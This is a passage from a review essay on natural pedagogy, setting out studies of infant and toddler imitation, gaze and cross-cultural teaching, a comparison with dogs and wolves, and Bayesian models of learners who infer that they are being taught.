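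Toddlers could score from 0 to 8 for copying, with points for each step and for doing the steps in order. The median was 0.5 for the 24 toddlers who had seen the phone and 1 for the 24 who had seen the watch, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.291). In a second experiment, toddlers who had seen no demonstration scored significantly lower than both groups, so the task measures imitation. Toddlers who saw the greeting and the demonstration without interruption had a median of 1.

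Flatebø and colleagues suggest that children of this age may be so used to phones that they no longer see them as a break in communication, or that a child who feels left out when an adult picks up her phone may copy her to win back her attention, which would hide the expected effect. Both are possible, but a simpler reason may be that the typical score was only 1 out of 8, which left little room for the phone to reduce copying. The woman in the video also joined the toddlers live for the test, told them "We have the same things" and said it was their turn. That could have led them to see the video as a lesson in retrospect, whatever she had been doing with her phone.

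The experiment provides little evidence about whether ostensive cues help toddlers learn, because the woman greeted every toddler who saw a demonstration. We therefore don't know whether the greeting affected copying in this task. If toddlers copy the sock trick as often from someone who never greets them, even a toddler who knows that a person on the phone isn't talking to him would have no reason to copy her less.

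## Observation in homes, in different cultures and of dogs

Most experiments on ostensive cues put a baby in front of a screen or a table with one adult in view. In everyday life, the baby has toys within reach and a parent whose hands are usually busy, so he may not be looking at her face when she looks at his. Ostensive cues can help him learn in everyday life only if they occur there and he notices them.

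### Faces and hands during play

In *Watch the hands*, Deák, Krasno and colleagues (2014) filmed 35 mothers at home with their babies, aged three to 11 months. Each mother sat facing her baby and played with him using two or three of his toys. The babies looked at their mothers' faces only 12.8% of the time. While their mothers were holding a toy, the babies looked at it 46.9% of the time and at other objects 29.4% of the time.

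Yu and Smith (2013), in *Joint Attention without Gaze Following*, got similar figures from 17 one-year-olds playing with their parents in a laboratory. Both wore head-mounted eye-trackers, which record the wearer's view and where in it the wearer is looking. The babies looked at the parent's face 11.6% of the time and at the toys 62.1%. Babies watch hands even when an adult is plainly showing them something. Boyer, Harding and Bertenthal, in *The temporal dynamics of infants' joint attention*, used videos of women who talked to the viewer while stacking rings or dressing a toy animal. Babies of eight and 12 months, like adults, looked more at the hands and objects than at the faces.

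Eye contact may play a role even when babies spend little time looking at faces, because a glance may be enough. Yu and Smith's babies looked at the parent's face about every 13 seconds, for a second and a half on average. The timing of eye contact is more of a problem for natural pedagogy, which predicts that a baby who has just met his mother's eyes will look for whatever she wants to show him. Yu and Smith found no reliable change in eye contact during the five seconds before parent and child settled on the same toy, though with 17 pairs they could easily have missed a modest change.

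The parent's use of her hands did change. When she was the first to look at a toy, she was usually more likely than at other times to be holding it already, and the baby looked at it too within about a second. People look at what they are handling, so a baby who watches his mother's hands can tell what she is looking at without seeing her eyes. A defender of natural pedagogy could rightly say that holding up a toy is one of the gestures a baby with a referential expectation should follow, but a moving toy would probably also attract a baby whom nobody had addressed.

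In the home recordings, the mothers looked at their babies' faces 80.6% of the time. If a mother is nearly always looking at her baby, he can't learn much from her gaze about which moments contain a lesson. A change in her voice or her use of his name might be more informative, because these presumably happen less often.

Deák and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether babies could learn gaze following from rewards. They found moments when a baby looked at his mother's face while she was looking at an object, and noted where he looked next. He was 7.3 times as likely to find something interesting in the direction of her gaze as somewhere else. Babies of three to five months had about 21 such rewarding experiences per hour of play, compared with fewer than four that would have taught them the wrong lesson.

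These babies had hardly begun to follow gaze. In all the recordings, the researchers found only 12 cases in which a baby turned to what his mother was looking at with no other cue, such as a moving hand, to guide him. The home recordings therefore show that babies have the experience that reward learning requires, but not that they learn from it, or what they conclude about a toy once they are looking at it.

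### "Look!" and the name of the toy

Sun and Yoshida (2022), in *Why the parent's gaze is so powerful in organizing the infant's gaze*, examined which parental cues accompany infants' sustained attention, defined as a look at a toy lasting more than three seconds. In their laboratory, 43 babies aged five to 18 months and their parents played for just over five minutes wearing head-mounted cameras and eye-trackers. The parents had a list of words to use, such as "bunny" and "car". The table gives the estimated probability of sustained attention when the parent was not touching the toy.

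| What the parent said | Parent not looking at the toy | Parent looking at the toy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24% | 27% |
| Something that included the target word | 26% | 33% |
| Anything else | 15% | 21% |

A parent's look combined with the toy's name was associated with more sustained attention than either alone. A look combined with other talk, such as "Look!" or the child's name, was associated with less sustained attention than silence. This seems to be evidence against natural pedagogy, because the child's name is an ostensive cue, unlike the toy's name. The advantage of naming was smaller when the parent was also handling the toy, which was more usual (29% with the toy's name and 25% with other talk).

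However, Sun and Yoshida grouped all utterances without the target word together, including remarks like "That's so fun!", so the figures don't isolate the effect of calling a child by name. The direction of influence is also unclear. Parents tended to name a toy about two seconds after the baby had turned to it, and they may well say "Look!" when his attention is already wandering. A baby who hears his name and looks up at his mother would also count as less attentive because he has stopped looking at the toy, even though he has done what Csibra expects an addressee to do. The results are better evidence of what keeps a baby looking at something than of what tells him that a message is coming.

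### Do people everywhere teach?

All these families lived in the United States, where parents often sit face to face with their babies and talk to them. In many other communities, adults hold babies close instead. If natural pedagogy is a human adaptation, adults there should still demonstrate things to children, but many anthropologists have reported that they seldom do.

Researchers have long disputed how common teaching is across cultures. *Teaching in hunter–gatherer infancy* recounts that Margaret Mead contrasted small-scale "learning cultures", where children take the initiative, with "teaching cultures", where teachers decide what children should know. Barbara Rogoff has described Mayan children who learn by watching adults and joining in with their work. David Lancy went further, concluding from the reports of anthropologists and historians that teaching is rare even if it means only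 "self-conscious demonstration", and that people have mostly passed on their culture without it.

Csibra and Gergely reply that researchers who look for something like school will overlook brief demonstrations. They also argue that watching and joining in aren't enough when a skill is cognitively opaque. The first point is partly about definitions, since Lancy also uses "teaching" for instruction by dedicated adults who adapt it to the student. Researchers could also make the opposite mistake, since with a broad enough definition they could find teaching anywhere. *Oral Storytelling as Evidence of Pedagogy in Forager Societies* treats even storytelling as pedagogy.

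Counts of teaching are useful if researchers define what they counted. For *Teaching in hunter–gatherer infancy*, Barry Hewlett and Casey Roulette filmed ten Aka infants aged 12 to 14 months for about an hour each. The Aka are hunter-gatherers in central Africa who value personal autonomy highly and avoid telling others, including children, what to do. Hewlett and Roulette counted an event as teaching if someone changed their behaviour to help the infant learn a skill or piece of knowledge. They classed it as natural pedagogy if that person also pointed, made eye contact, used the infant's name or gave a similar cue.

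The study found 169 teaching events, or about 17 an hour. Natural pedagogy was the most common kind, at 4.1 events an hour, though one infant experienced ten and two experienced none. Aka parents let one-year-olds handle knives and machetes, and they showed infants how to cut with a knife, dig for yams and hold a baby. Nearly half of the teaching events lasted less than three seconds, which supports the claim that other anthropologists could have missed them.

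Hewlett probably got a higher count because he filmed mostly in the morning and late afternoon, when adults were relaxing in camp. Current research suggests that teaching falls to two or three episodes a day as children get older, so anthropologists who watched older children may have described them accurately. Even these infants spent more time practising skills (about nine minutes an hour) than being taught (about four).

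The Aka also used different cues from those in most experiments. In ten hours, the researchers heard no infant-directed speech, and verbal explanations were rare. Adults relied more on touch and pointing, and the infants spent about 30% of the time on a caregiver's lap facing outwards, where they couldn't see the caregiver's eyes. This makes it harder to believe that infant-directed speech is essential to human teaching, though it doesn't contradict natural pedagogy, because babies can learn new cues. However, babies in Vanuatu, where parents also spend less time face to face with them, looked longer at the right toy after hearing infant-directed speech.

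It is less clear whether the cues helped the Aka infants learn. The infants copied the skill immediately after 41% of the natural pedagogy events, and those who experienced more of these events copied more overall (R² = 0.47, p = 0.029). With only ten infants, this correlation is uncertain, and parents may teach more when an infant likes to copy. About 70% of all copying happened during teaching, which took up only a small part of the hour. But the camera followed the infant, so the researchers could more easily spot him copying someone beside him than someone across the camp. They also didn't test what the infants had learned or whether the infants generalized it.

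Evidence on what foragers teach is mixed. According to *Development of social learning and play in BaYaka hunter-gatherers of Congo*, people taught mainly abstract information, to children of all ages, while children learned visible skills by observation and imitation. Csibra and Gergely's argument about opaque knowledge would predict this division. The Aka, however, taught many things that an infant could see people doing around the camp every day. If they taught such skills as readily as opaque ones, opacity can't be the main reason they teach.

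Reliable figures on how often adults in different communities talk to babies are also scarce. *Early language experience in a Tseltal Mayan village* (Casillas, 2020) notes that most earlier reports of infrequent child-directed speech came from detailed description rather than reproducible measurements.

### Mayan and US toddlers

In several earlier studies, 18-month-olds copied an adult more when she addressed them than when they only watched her, but those toddlers came from communities where adults often teach children directly. *Child-directed teaching and social learning at 18 months of age* (Shneidman, Gaskins and Woodward, 2016) therefore compared toddlers in the United States with toddlers in a Yucatec Mayan village, where children reportedly receive little direct instruction. An adult taught each toddler to use some unfamiliar objects on one day, and on another day the toddler watched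 people use different objects.

The Mayan toddlers copied about equally in both conditions. In the United States, toddlers whom the adult taught on the first visit copied more overall than those who only watched then. The obvious interpretation is that children learn to value being addressed if that is how adults around them usually teach. Heyes's cultural pedagogy predicts this. If children were born ready to learn from teaching, it should have helped the Mayan toddlers too.

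Both results call for caution. The Mayan result is null, so it doesn't exclude a smaller benefit. The US result concerns how much each toddler copied across both visits, so it isn't a simple comparison between being taught and watching. Toddlers who had a lesson on the first day may have treated the second day as a lesson too, which would be a sensible inference about the adults but would obscure the difference between the two conditions.

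Even in the United States, being addressed may matter only for a while. In *Why Do Child-Directed Interactions Support Imitative Learning in Young Children?*, Shneidman, Todd and Woodward note that child-directed cues help children copy new actions at 18 months but not at two years. Mayan toddlers, who have more practice in learning by observation, might stop needing the cues earlier. Testing them at 12 months or younger would help show whether this is so or whether they never needed the cues.

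In *Learning From Others and Spontaneous Exploration*, Shneidman, Gweon and colleagues (2016) found that 77 US two-year-olds explored a toy less after a complete lesson, as Bonawitz and colleagues' preschoolers had. In a second experiment, 66 Mayan and US two-year-olds also explored in a more restricted way after being taught. A child may therefore be able to infer that a teacher has shown him what matters without much experience of lessons, even if being taught doesn't make him copy more.

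### Gaze following in 17 communities

The largest cross-cultural study, *A universal of human social cognition* (Bohn, Prein and colleagues, 2026), tested gaze following in 1,377 children from 17 communities in 14 countries. The children were five and a half years old on average. On a tablet, a cartoon character watched a balloon fall behind a hedge. The child could see the character's eyes but not the balloon, and had to touch where it had landed.

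Bohn and colleagues wanted to know whether children everywhere solve this problem in the same way, even if some are better at it. In their model, a child imagines a line from the centre of the character's eye through the pupil and looks for the point where it reaches the ground. The child can't see the centre of the eye, so the line will be a little off. The same error in the angle matters more when the character looks to the side, just as a torch makes a wider patch of light when it points at the floor at a slant. In a simplified version with one eye at height h, a small error of δ radians misplaces the balloon by about

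e = δ × (h² + x²) / h

where x is the balloon's sideways distance from the point directly below the eye. If the balloon lands directly below, x is 0 and the error is δ × h. If it lands as far to the side as the eye is high, the error is twice as large. A graph of errors against landing places should therefore be U-shaped.

The researchers found this pattern in all 17 communities, though where it was weakest the estimate was just compatible with no effect. Children who ignored the eyes and always touched the middle of the screen would also make larger errors at the sides. But in every community the data favoured the gaze model over this explanation, and over random guessing, by a factor of more than 100,000.

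Average accuracy varied between communities, but individuals within them differed more. Much of the variation between communities may have come from children's experience with touchscreens, as the correlation between the proportion of children in each community with access to one and the average error was −0.90. Comparisons between cultures can easily confuse a skill with familiarity with the test. The same problem could affect studies in which a visiting adult shows strange objects to a Mayan toddler.

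The common pattern is good evidence that children in very different places use similar geometry to work out where someone is looking. But it doesn't confirm natural pedagogy. The researchers told every child that the characters wanted to help, so they couldn't compare children who were addressed with children who weren't. Children need the same geometry whether they follow gaze because they expect a message, have found it rewarding, or want to win a game. Many other primates follow gaze too. To test natural pedagogy across cultures, researchers would have to vary whether the character addresses the child and then measure what the child learns.

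### Dogs and wolves

Dogs are a useful comparison because they live with people and often hear their own names, but they didn't evolve to learn toolmaking from people. Topál and colleagues gave dogs the A-not-B search task, which babies often fail. The dogs searched in the wrong place in 75% of trials when the experimenter addressed them, 39% when he didn't, and 17% when a transparent string moved the toy without his involvement.

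Yong (2009), in *Dogs and babies prone to same classic mistake*, reports that the researchers tested a dozen dogs and ten wolves with extensive experience of people. The wolves did well in every condition. Yong argues that the cues didn't just distract the dogs, because a distracted dog would search both places equally often. This argument rules out random searching, but not the distraction that Spencer and colleagues proposed for babies, in which babies remember the new place less well and so follow an old habit.

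The researchers then had a different person hide the toy in its new place. Babies kept making the error, but dogs stopped. Topál and colleagues conclude that the signals have different functions for the two species. In Yong's account, babies learn a rule about where the toy belongs that applies no matter who hides it, while dogs link what they learn to a particular person. A dog might take the cues as something like an instruction to search the old hiding place, and stop obeying it when that person leaves.

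The change of experimenter is weaker evidence about babies than about dogs. A baby who was merely in the habit of reaching for A would keep making the error whoever hid the toy. And a new person might simply make a dog watch more carefully. *Comment on "Differential sensitivity to human communication"* (2010) objects that the search task was atypical and that the condition without a person was an inadequate control. The second objection doesn't affect the difference between 75% and 39%, since a person hid the toy in both conditions.

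In 2012 Ernő Téglás and colleagues adapted Senju and Csibra's gaze-following experiment for dogs. The dogs followed a person's gaze to an object only if the person had first made eye contact and spoken to them in a voice meant for dogs. This suggests that dogs also have a referential expectation. But the design shares the original's weaknesses, so the dogs' failure to follow gaze when nobody addressed them could be another weak null result. The dogs may also have learned from experience that a person who speaks to them in that voice is about to look at something worth having.

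Other tests support the idea that dogs notice when someone is addressing them. Juliane Kaminski and colleagues found in 2012 that dogs use eye contact, and to a lesser extent their names, to tell whether a person is communicating with them. In 2008 Zsófia Virányi and colleagues compared hand-raised dogs and wolves at four months old. The dogs were more willing to keep eye contact and better at using a pointing gesture to find food. Since both had grown up with people, the difference is probably partly inherited, though wolves could learn to respond to such signals with training. Topál and colleagues suggest that dogs and humans evolved their sensitivity to these signals separately.

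Chimpanzees are more closely related to us than dogs are, and Masako Myowa-Yamakoshi and colleagues reported in 2003 that infant chimpanzees also prefer human faces that look at them. Yet great apes are generally poor at using human pointing to find food. An animal can therefore prefer eye contact without understanding much about what a person is referring to.

If dogs have both the preference for ostensive cues and a referential expectation but don't generalize what people show them, the three parts of natural pedagogy can exist separately. This would be consistent with the theory, because Csibra and Gergely claim only that communicating general knowledge is unique to humans. But babies' interest in eye contact and their gaze following would be poor evidence that they expect to be taught, since dogs would show both without expecting it. The case for a special human adaptation would then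 depend almost entirely on the genericity bias.

Sensitivity to ostensive cues in dogs would also weaken the argument that this sensitivity must have evolved for teaching. A dog that notices when someone is talking to it can obey, cooperate and get fed without learning anything general about the world. Human babies could have inherited a similar sensitivity because it helped them bond or cooperate with adults, and then learned from experience that what adults show them often applies more generally.

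## Mathematical models of a learner who infers that it is being taught

Ostensive cues help babies learn only if a demonstration supports different conclusions from an incidental action, whether babies inherit their sensitivity to the cues or acquire it. Cognitive scientists use probability theory to work out how different those conclusions should be. Their models describe what an ideal learner would conclude from the evidence, so they can show that a child's inference is reasonable, but not how the child arrives at it.

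### From a literal learner to a pragmatic one

The standard model comes from *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, by Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014). It starts with a literal learner, who treats every demonstration as an incidental action. As an illustration, suppose that a child sees a new toy and thinks it equally likely to have one function or two. Let h be a hypothesis about the toy and d the data, meaning what the child sees. P(h) is his belief in the hypothesis beforehand, and P(d | h) is the probability of seeing the data if the hypothesis is true. Bayes' rule gives his belief afterwards:

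P_literal(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / Σ P(d | h′) × P(h′)

The sum runs over every hypothesis h′ that he is considering, which makes his beliefs add up to 1.

The child watches someone use one function of a toy. If the toy has only one function, the person could not have done anything else. If it has two, let's say that someone who is just playing uses only that one half the time and both the other half. If the child initially thought one function and two were equally likely, her belief that the toy has a single function is now (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), or about 0.67.

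A teacher doesn't choose what to show at random. She prefers data that will lead the learner to the truth:

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so dividing by the total gives probabilities. The number α measures how strongly the teacher prefers the most helpful data. If α is 0, she picks at random from everything that is true of the toy, just as the person playing with it does. If α is very large, she always picks the most helpful demonstration. Shafto and colleagues set α to 1. They point out that always picking the best demonstration is risky for a teacher who may be wrong about what the learner already thinks.

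Suppose the toy has two functions and the teacher assumes the child is a literal learner. She expects him to assign the truth a probability of only 1/3 if she shows one function, and 1 if she shows both. With α = 1, she shows only one function a quarter of the time. With α = 2, she does so a tenth of the time, because (1/3)² / ((1/3)² + 1) = 0.1.

A pragmatic learner assumes that the demonstrator chose the data to teach him, so he puts the teacher's probabilities into Bayes' rule:

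P_pragmatic(h | d) = P_teacher(d | h) × P(h) / Σ P_teacher(d | h′) × P(h′)

If the learner expects a teacher to show only one function of a two-function toy one time in ten, his belief that the toy has a single function is 1 / (1 + 0.1), or 0.91. The literal learner saw the same demonstration, but his belief reached only 0.67. This reasoning would lead a preschooler to stop exploring a toy after a complete lesson.

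### When the recursion settles

A teacher who realizes that the child is pragmatic should choose her data accordingly, and the child should take that into account too. Each can keep adjusting to the other. With α = 1, the probability that the teacher shows only one of two functions starts at 1/2 and falls to 1/4, 1/6, 1/8 and 1/10. The child's belief that there is only one function rises from 2/3 to 4/5, 6/7, 8/9 and 10/11. The teacher's probability therefore takes four rounds to reach 1/10 with α = 1, but only one round with α = 2.

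The recursion settles at a fixed point, where another round changes nothing. In this example, the beliefs approach certainty without ever reaching it. *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference* (2018) explains a similar case with two concepts. If the teacher had meant the second concept, she would have used the example that fits only that concept, so when she doesn't, she must mean the first.

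In *Optimal Cooperative Inference*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017) showed that the procedure is simple when every hypothesis and every piece of data is equally likely beforehand. One writes the probabilities in a table, with data in the rows and hypotheses in the columns, rescales each row to add up to 1, then each column, and repeats. Mathematicians already knew conditions under which this procedure, called Sinkhorn iteration, converges. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (2019) extends the result to hypotheses that are not equally likely.

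The recursion can have several fixed points, and the starting probabilities determine which one it reaches. Suppose that a teacher can knock once or twice to tell a child that a pan is hot or cold. Both "one knock for hot" and "one knock for cold" are stable. But if one knock means hot 60% of the time and two knocks mean cold 60% of the time, the recursion with α = 1 leaves both figures at 60%. The recursion works in the toy example because a toy with one function can't be used to show two. Without some asymmetry of this kind, two people can't arrive at a code by reasoning, however well each understands the other.

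Yang and colleagues measure how well a teacher and learner communicate by the probability the learner assigns to the true hypothesis, averaged over the hypotheses. In the toy example, a literal learner averages 0.67 if he watches someone playing and 0.80 if he watches the teacher who shows only one of two functions one time in ten. A pragmatic learner watching that teacher averages 0.91. Slightly more than half of the improvement from 0.67 to 0.91 therefore comes from the teacher's better choice of data, and a learner gets that part even if he doesn't know he is being taught.

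### Rectangles, lines and causes

Shafto and colleagues tested their model on adults in three experiments. In one, 73 students played a game in which a teacher could see a hidden rectangle and marked points as inside or outside it, and a learner had to draw the rectangle from those points. A learner who sees random points needs six particular ones to be certain of the answer, but a good teacher can convey a lot by marking two opposite corners.

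The students taught this way. After adjustment for area, 87% of the points they placed inside the rectangle were in its corners, and 97% of those outside were close to its edge. Learners who saw two points inside, and believed a teacher had chosen them, drew rectangles with the points near the corners. Learners in a comparison group did not, but they had picked their own points, so they also saw different examples.

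The second experiment avoids this problem. Eighty-four people saw three lines of different lengths, all examples of a made-up category, and rated whether other lines belonged to it. Some were told that a person had selected the three examples to teach the category, and others that the examples were a random sample. Within each group, some people saw examples selected for teaching and others saw a random sample. People who believed that a teacher had selected the examples accepted a narrower range of lines (p < 0.005), whichever kind they had seen. The model predicts this, because a teacher would include a short line and a long one to mark the category's limits. The result is good evidence that people's beliefs about why someone chose the examples affect what they learn from them.

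In the third experiment, 86 students taught or learned which of three variables caused the others. The teachers' choices closely matched the model's predictions, with correlations from 0.94 to 0.97. The learners matched them less closely. Those who had first played the teacher showed all four predicted effects, while those who had not showed only two. There was a similar difference in the rectangle game. Shafto and colleagues suggest that people who have taught remember which examples they used, so they don't have to work out the teacher's reasoning from scratch. If university students need practice as teachers to draw some of these inferences, it would be surprising if babies drew them in the same way.

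### Adding the possibility that nobody is teaching

All the learners in these experiments were told whether they had a teacher. A child at the kitchen table has to infer it. One can add this step to the model with a hidden variable T, which is true if the action is a teaching act and false if it is an incidental action. The learner then infers h and T together. If c is a cue such as eye contact,

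P(h, T | d, c) ∝ P(T) × P(c | T) × P(h) × P(d | h, T)

The last term is the teacher's probability if T is true and the incidental user's if T is false. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) describe this kind of joint inference in *Communication in Action*. In their example, an observer wonders both where someone thinks the cookies are and whether she is trying to show him.

Suppose that one in five of the adult's actions with toys are teaching acts, so P(T) is 0.2. Eye contact is four times as likely when she is teaching as when she is not. The odds of teaching start at 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4. Eye contact multiplies them by four, which makes them even, so the probability of teaching is now 0.5.

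Then she shows one function. If the toy has two, the probability that she would show only that one is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.3. The child therefore believes that the toy has only one function with probability 1 / 1.3, or 0.77, which is between the literal learner's 0.67 and the pragmatic learner's 0.91.

The action is also evidence about T. A child who doesn't yet know how many functions the toy has expects a teacher to show only one with probability 0.55, and an incidental user to do so with probability 0.75. Seeing only one function therefore lowers the child's probability of being taught from 0.5 to 0.42. Seeing both would instead have raised it to 0.64.

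| What the child has seen | Probability that it is a teaching act | Belief in a single function |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Eye contact | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Eye contact, then one function | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Eye contact, then both functions | 0.64 | 0 |
| One function, when he couldn't see her eyes | 0.15 | 0.70 |

The cue moves the learner partway from one conclusion to the other without making him look harder at anything, so the attention account leaves out this effect of ostensive cues.

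A mother's look is probably weaker evidence of teaching than the eye contact in the illustration. The mothers recorded at home looked at their babies' faces about 81% of the time, so even if a mother always looked at her baby while teaching, her look could raise the probability of teaching from 0.2 only to 0.2 / 0.81, or about 0.25. Cues that usually occur together are also weaker evidence than they seem. If an adult who says a child's name is nearly always looking at him already, the look adds little evidence beyond the name.

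Shafto and colleagues suggest a more gradual version, in which the learner estimates α from the data a person provides. The toy example is a special case, with α = 0 for the incidental user and α = 2 for the teacher. A child who has seen his uncle leave out important things several times could conclude that his uncle's α is low and infer less from what his uncle shows him next.

In Shafto and colleagues' model, being taught affects P(d | h), because a teacher selects her data differently. Natural pedagogy adds a genericity bias, which affects the prior P(h), because a child who is being taught expects the lesson to be about a kind of thing. Shafto and colleagues regard the two effects as complementary. The effects could also be hard to tell apart, since both can make a child more confident of a general conclusion after the same demonstration. In the toy example, the learner's confidence rises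 from 0.67 to 0.91 with no change in the prior. Sperber's explanation of generalization, that people show things worth knowing, needs only a change in P(d | h).

A toddler who notices that an adult is addressing him, but doesn't consider why she chose what to show, uses only one of the model's two parts. He will become more confident that he is being taught (T), but his belief in h will stay at 0.67 because, for him, P(d | h, T) is the same for both values of T.

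There is some evidence that older listeners both draw conclusions from what a speaker indicates and consider whether the speaker is communicating intentionally. *Pragmatics as Social Inference About Intentional Action* reports six word-learning experiments in which people drew conclusions from what a speaker chose to indicate, whether by word or gesture, and took into account what the speaker knew. They did not draw these conclusions when the movements before the speaker's words were not part of an intentional act of communication.

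### Showing and doing

A teacher demonstrating a toy with two functions has very few options, but most demonstrations are sequences of actions, and each action has a practical effect as well as whatever it teaches. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) extended the teaching model to such sequences in *Showing versus doing*. The paper builds on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers an agent's goal or reward from its behaviour.

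Their model has the same three layers as before. It begins with a person who is just doing a task. She is in some situation s, such as a square on a grid, and can take various actions a. The reward function R specifies what each place is worth to her. Q(s, a) is the total reward she can expect if she takes action a now and does as well as possible afterwards. She chooses each action with probability

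P_doing(a | s, R) ∝ exp(Q(s, a) / λ)

where λ measures how random her choices are. When λ is close to 0 she always takes the best action, and when it is very large she picks at random. Multiplying these probabilities along a path j gives P_doing(j | R), the probability that she takes that path.

An observer who assumes that she is just doing the task uses Bayes' rule to infer R from her path. A person who is showing the task anticipates this, and prefers paths that will lead the observer to the right answer:

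P_showing(j | R) ∝ P_observing(R | j)^α

Here paths have replaced data, and reward functions have replaced hypotheses about the toy.

Ho and colleagues prove, in a very small case, that showing differs from doing. A person stands in the middle of the near row of a grid three squares wide and two deep, with a possible goal in each far corner. She can reach the left goal by stepping left and then forward, or by an equally long route, forward and then left. Stepping forward first would also fit heading for the right goal, so someone who is showing which goal she is heading for should step left first.

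The advantage can be tiny, because the observer also sees where she ends up. Suppose that when she wants the left goal, she goes left first half the time and forward first the other half. Suppose also that someone who wanted the right goal would reach the left one by mistake 1% of the time by going left first and 2% of the time by going forward first. The observer will then be 98% sure that she wanted the left goal if she went left first, and 96% sure if she went forward first.

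People make the distinction anyway. In the first experiment, 59 adults moved around a grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right one. Others, who were showing, earned it according to how well a partner who saw their moves would do. For two of the goals, the researchers could classify routes as more or less revealing. Out of three attempts at a goal, people who were showing took the more revealing route 1.82 times on average, compared with 1.05 for people who were just doing the task (p < 0.001). Those who were showing may have wanted the partner to recognize the goal early, which the model does not reward. They also swerved more on the way to the third goal, although the model had predicted no difference there.

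The second experiment gave people more to teach, because the grid had orange, purple and cyan tiles, and stepping on each colour was either safe or lost the player two points. The 58 participants knew which colours were safe. Those who were just doing the task took short routes to the goal, while those who were showing it wandered over the safe colours, stayed on them when they could have used plain white tiles, and went back and forth between them. On average, the people showing the task returned to an already visited tile 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times in the other group (p < 0.01).

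Safe tiles and extra steps carried no penalty, so none of this reduced their winnings, and the two groups won about the same amount. Someone showing a child how to cook a chicken also has to get dinner ready, and would presumably take fewer detours. The 2016 model can't represent this well, because once it has a list of reasonable paths, it ranks them only by what they teach. In *Communication in Action*, the demonstrator weighs both kinds of goal, like a father who wants his daughter to learn how to tie her shoes and also wants the shoes tied.

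Ho and colleagues then gave the recorded paths to a standard algorithm for inverse reinforcement learning, which treats every path as an attempt to do the task efficiently. It recovered the true rewards more accurately from showing than from doing, with both people's paths and model-generated ones. The algorithm is a literal learner, so this is the same kind of benefit as the rise from 0.67 to 0.80 in the toy example. The result is encouraging for training machines by demonstration, but it comes from one algorithm on one small grid, with people who lost nothing by demonstrating the tiles.

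### Movements with no practical purpose

In all these models, the action itself can be a clue to T. Suppose an adult opening a milk carton pauses halfway in 30% of her demonstrations but only 3% of the time when she just wants milk. Seeing the pause would raise the learner's probability of teaching from 0.2 to 0.71, even without eye contact.

In *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested whether people detect communication in this way. They proposed that an action looks communicative when it quickly becomes clear that it has no practical purpose. The movement has to be one that people rarely make for any practical reason, and repetition, as in waving or nodding, is an easy way to achieve this. Inefficiency alone isn't enough, because people also take roundabout routes when they are lost or avoiding something.

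In their first study, people watched a dot that represented someone walking, and rated how likely it was that the walker was trying to communicate with an observer overhead. Paths that strayed further from the shortest route got higher ratings (r = 0.80). In another study, adding repetitions to a path also raised the ratings. When the researchers added walls that gave the walker a reason for the same movements, the average rating fell from 4.64 to 2.99 out of 7. The wall study matters most because the dot moved in exactly the same way, so people were not just reacting to how strange the path looked.

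The researchers also built a model that adds up how well a path fits every practical goal:

P(W | a) ∝ P(W) × Σ P(a | g) × P(g | W)

W means that the walker is acting on the physical world, a is the movement so far, and g is a place she might be going. When no g explains the movement, W becomes unlikely. The model's predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.77. This rose to 0.90 when the researchers removed the two types of path where the model did worst, but removing the worst cases will improve almost any correlation. People gave higher ratings than the model did to walkers who retraced their steps, and lower ratings to walkers who meandered in one direction. This fits the idea that a signal should quickly become obvious.

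Other studies used videos of a woman whose eyes were never visible. She either made an ordinary movement, such as wiping her hands, or made it repeatedly in an odd place. People in the United States and Tsimane' people, who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon, had to say whether anyone else was in the room, a question that doesn't mention communication. After the odd, repeated movements, 95% of the Americans' answers and 79% of the Tsimane' answers were that someone else was there. After ordinary movements, 75% and 68% were that she was alone. The Tsimane' distinguished the movements less well when they had to pick the communicative one from a pair. They chose the odd one over the ordinary one in only about 56% to 58% of trials, compared with 84% for Americans.

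Royka and colleagues acknowledge that they treated practical and communicative goals as alternatives. A demonstration has both, since the adult who opens a carton slowly to show how it is done also gets it open. They also don't know when children start to make these inferences. *Infants are sensitive to the social signaling value of shared inefficient behaviors* notes that babies look longer at inefficient actions than at efficient ones, but they may simply be surprised.

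One-year-olds may not rely on inefficiency alone. Lighting a lamp with the forehead is very inefficient when the adult's hands are free, but when she ignored the babies, having her hands free made no significant difference to their copying. If babies do reason like the adults in these studies, though, the shivering actress is a poor control for eye contact, because her repeated movements had little practical purpose and a baby might have taken them for a signal.

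### The signalling game

Scott-Phillips, Kirby and Ritchie (2009) made the problem harder in *Signalling signalhood and the emergence of communication*. They removed every familiar cue and gave people nothing to communicate with except the movements they needed for the task. (Scott-Phillips, writing in the magazine The Psychologist, gives the everyday example of tilting a coffee cup to ask for more. Something about the tilt has to reveal that it is a request.)

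Two players, who never met, each controlled a stick man in his own box of four coloured squares. Each could see both boxes and both stick men, but only the colours in his own box. The players scored a point if their stick men finished on the same colour. The colours changed every round, and a pair's final score was its longest run of points, so lucky guesses helped little.

Only seven of the 12 pairs managed to communicate, although all the players were adults who already spoke a language. Five of the seven did it in much the same way. They first went to one colour, usually red, whenever they had it. Eventually one player had no red square, and instead of going straight to another colour he moved back and forth or ran around the box, meaning something like "No red!" His partner noticed that this was odd and stopped going to red, but didn't know which colour to choose instead. After some trial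 and error the movement came to mean, say, blue, and the pair soon agreed on signals for the other colours.

The partner in this story knew that there was a message before he knew what it was. Csibra proposed that babies who notice an ostensive cue form the same kind of placeholder for a message they don't yet know, but the people here were adults who had plenty of time to think.

The researchers then changed the game so that the colour on which a pair had just scored was never available to both players in the next round. Always going to red no longer worked, and only two of 12 new pairs learned to communicate. The researchers report this difference as significant (p = 0.035), but an exact test, which suits such small numbers better, gives a p-value of about 0.09. The difference in average scores was also significant (p = 0.026).

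In 17 pairs across both versions, a player tried to signal. The partner detected the signal in all six pairs that already had a default colour and in three of the 11 that did not.

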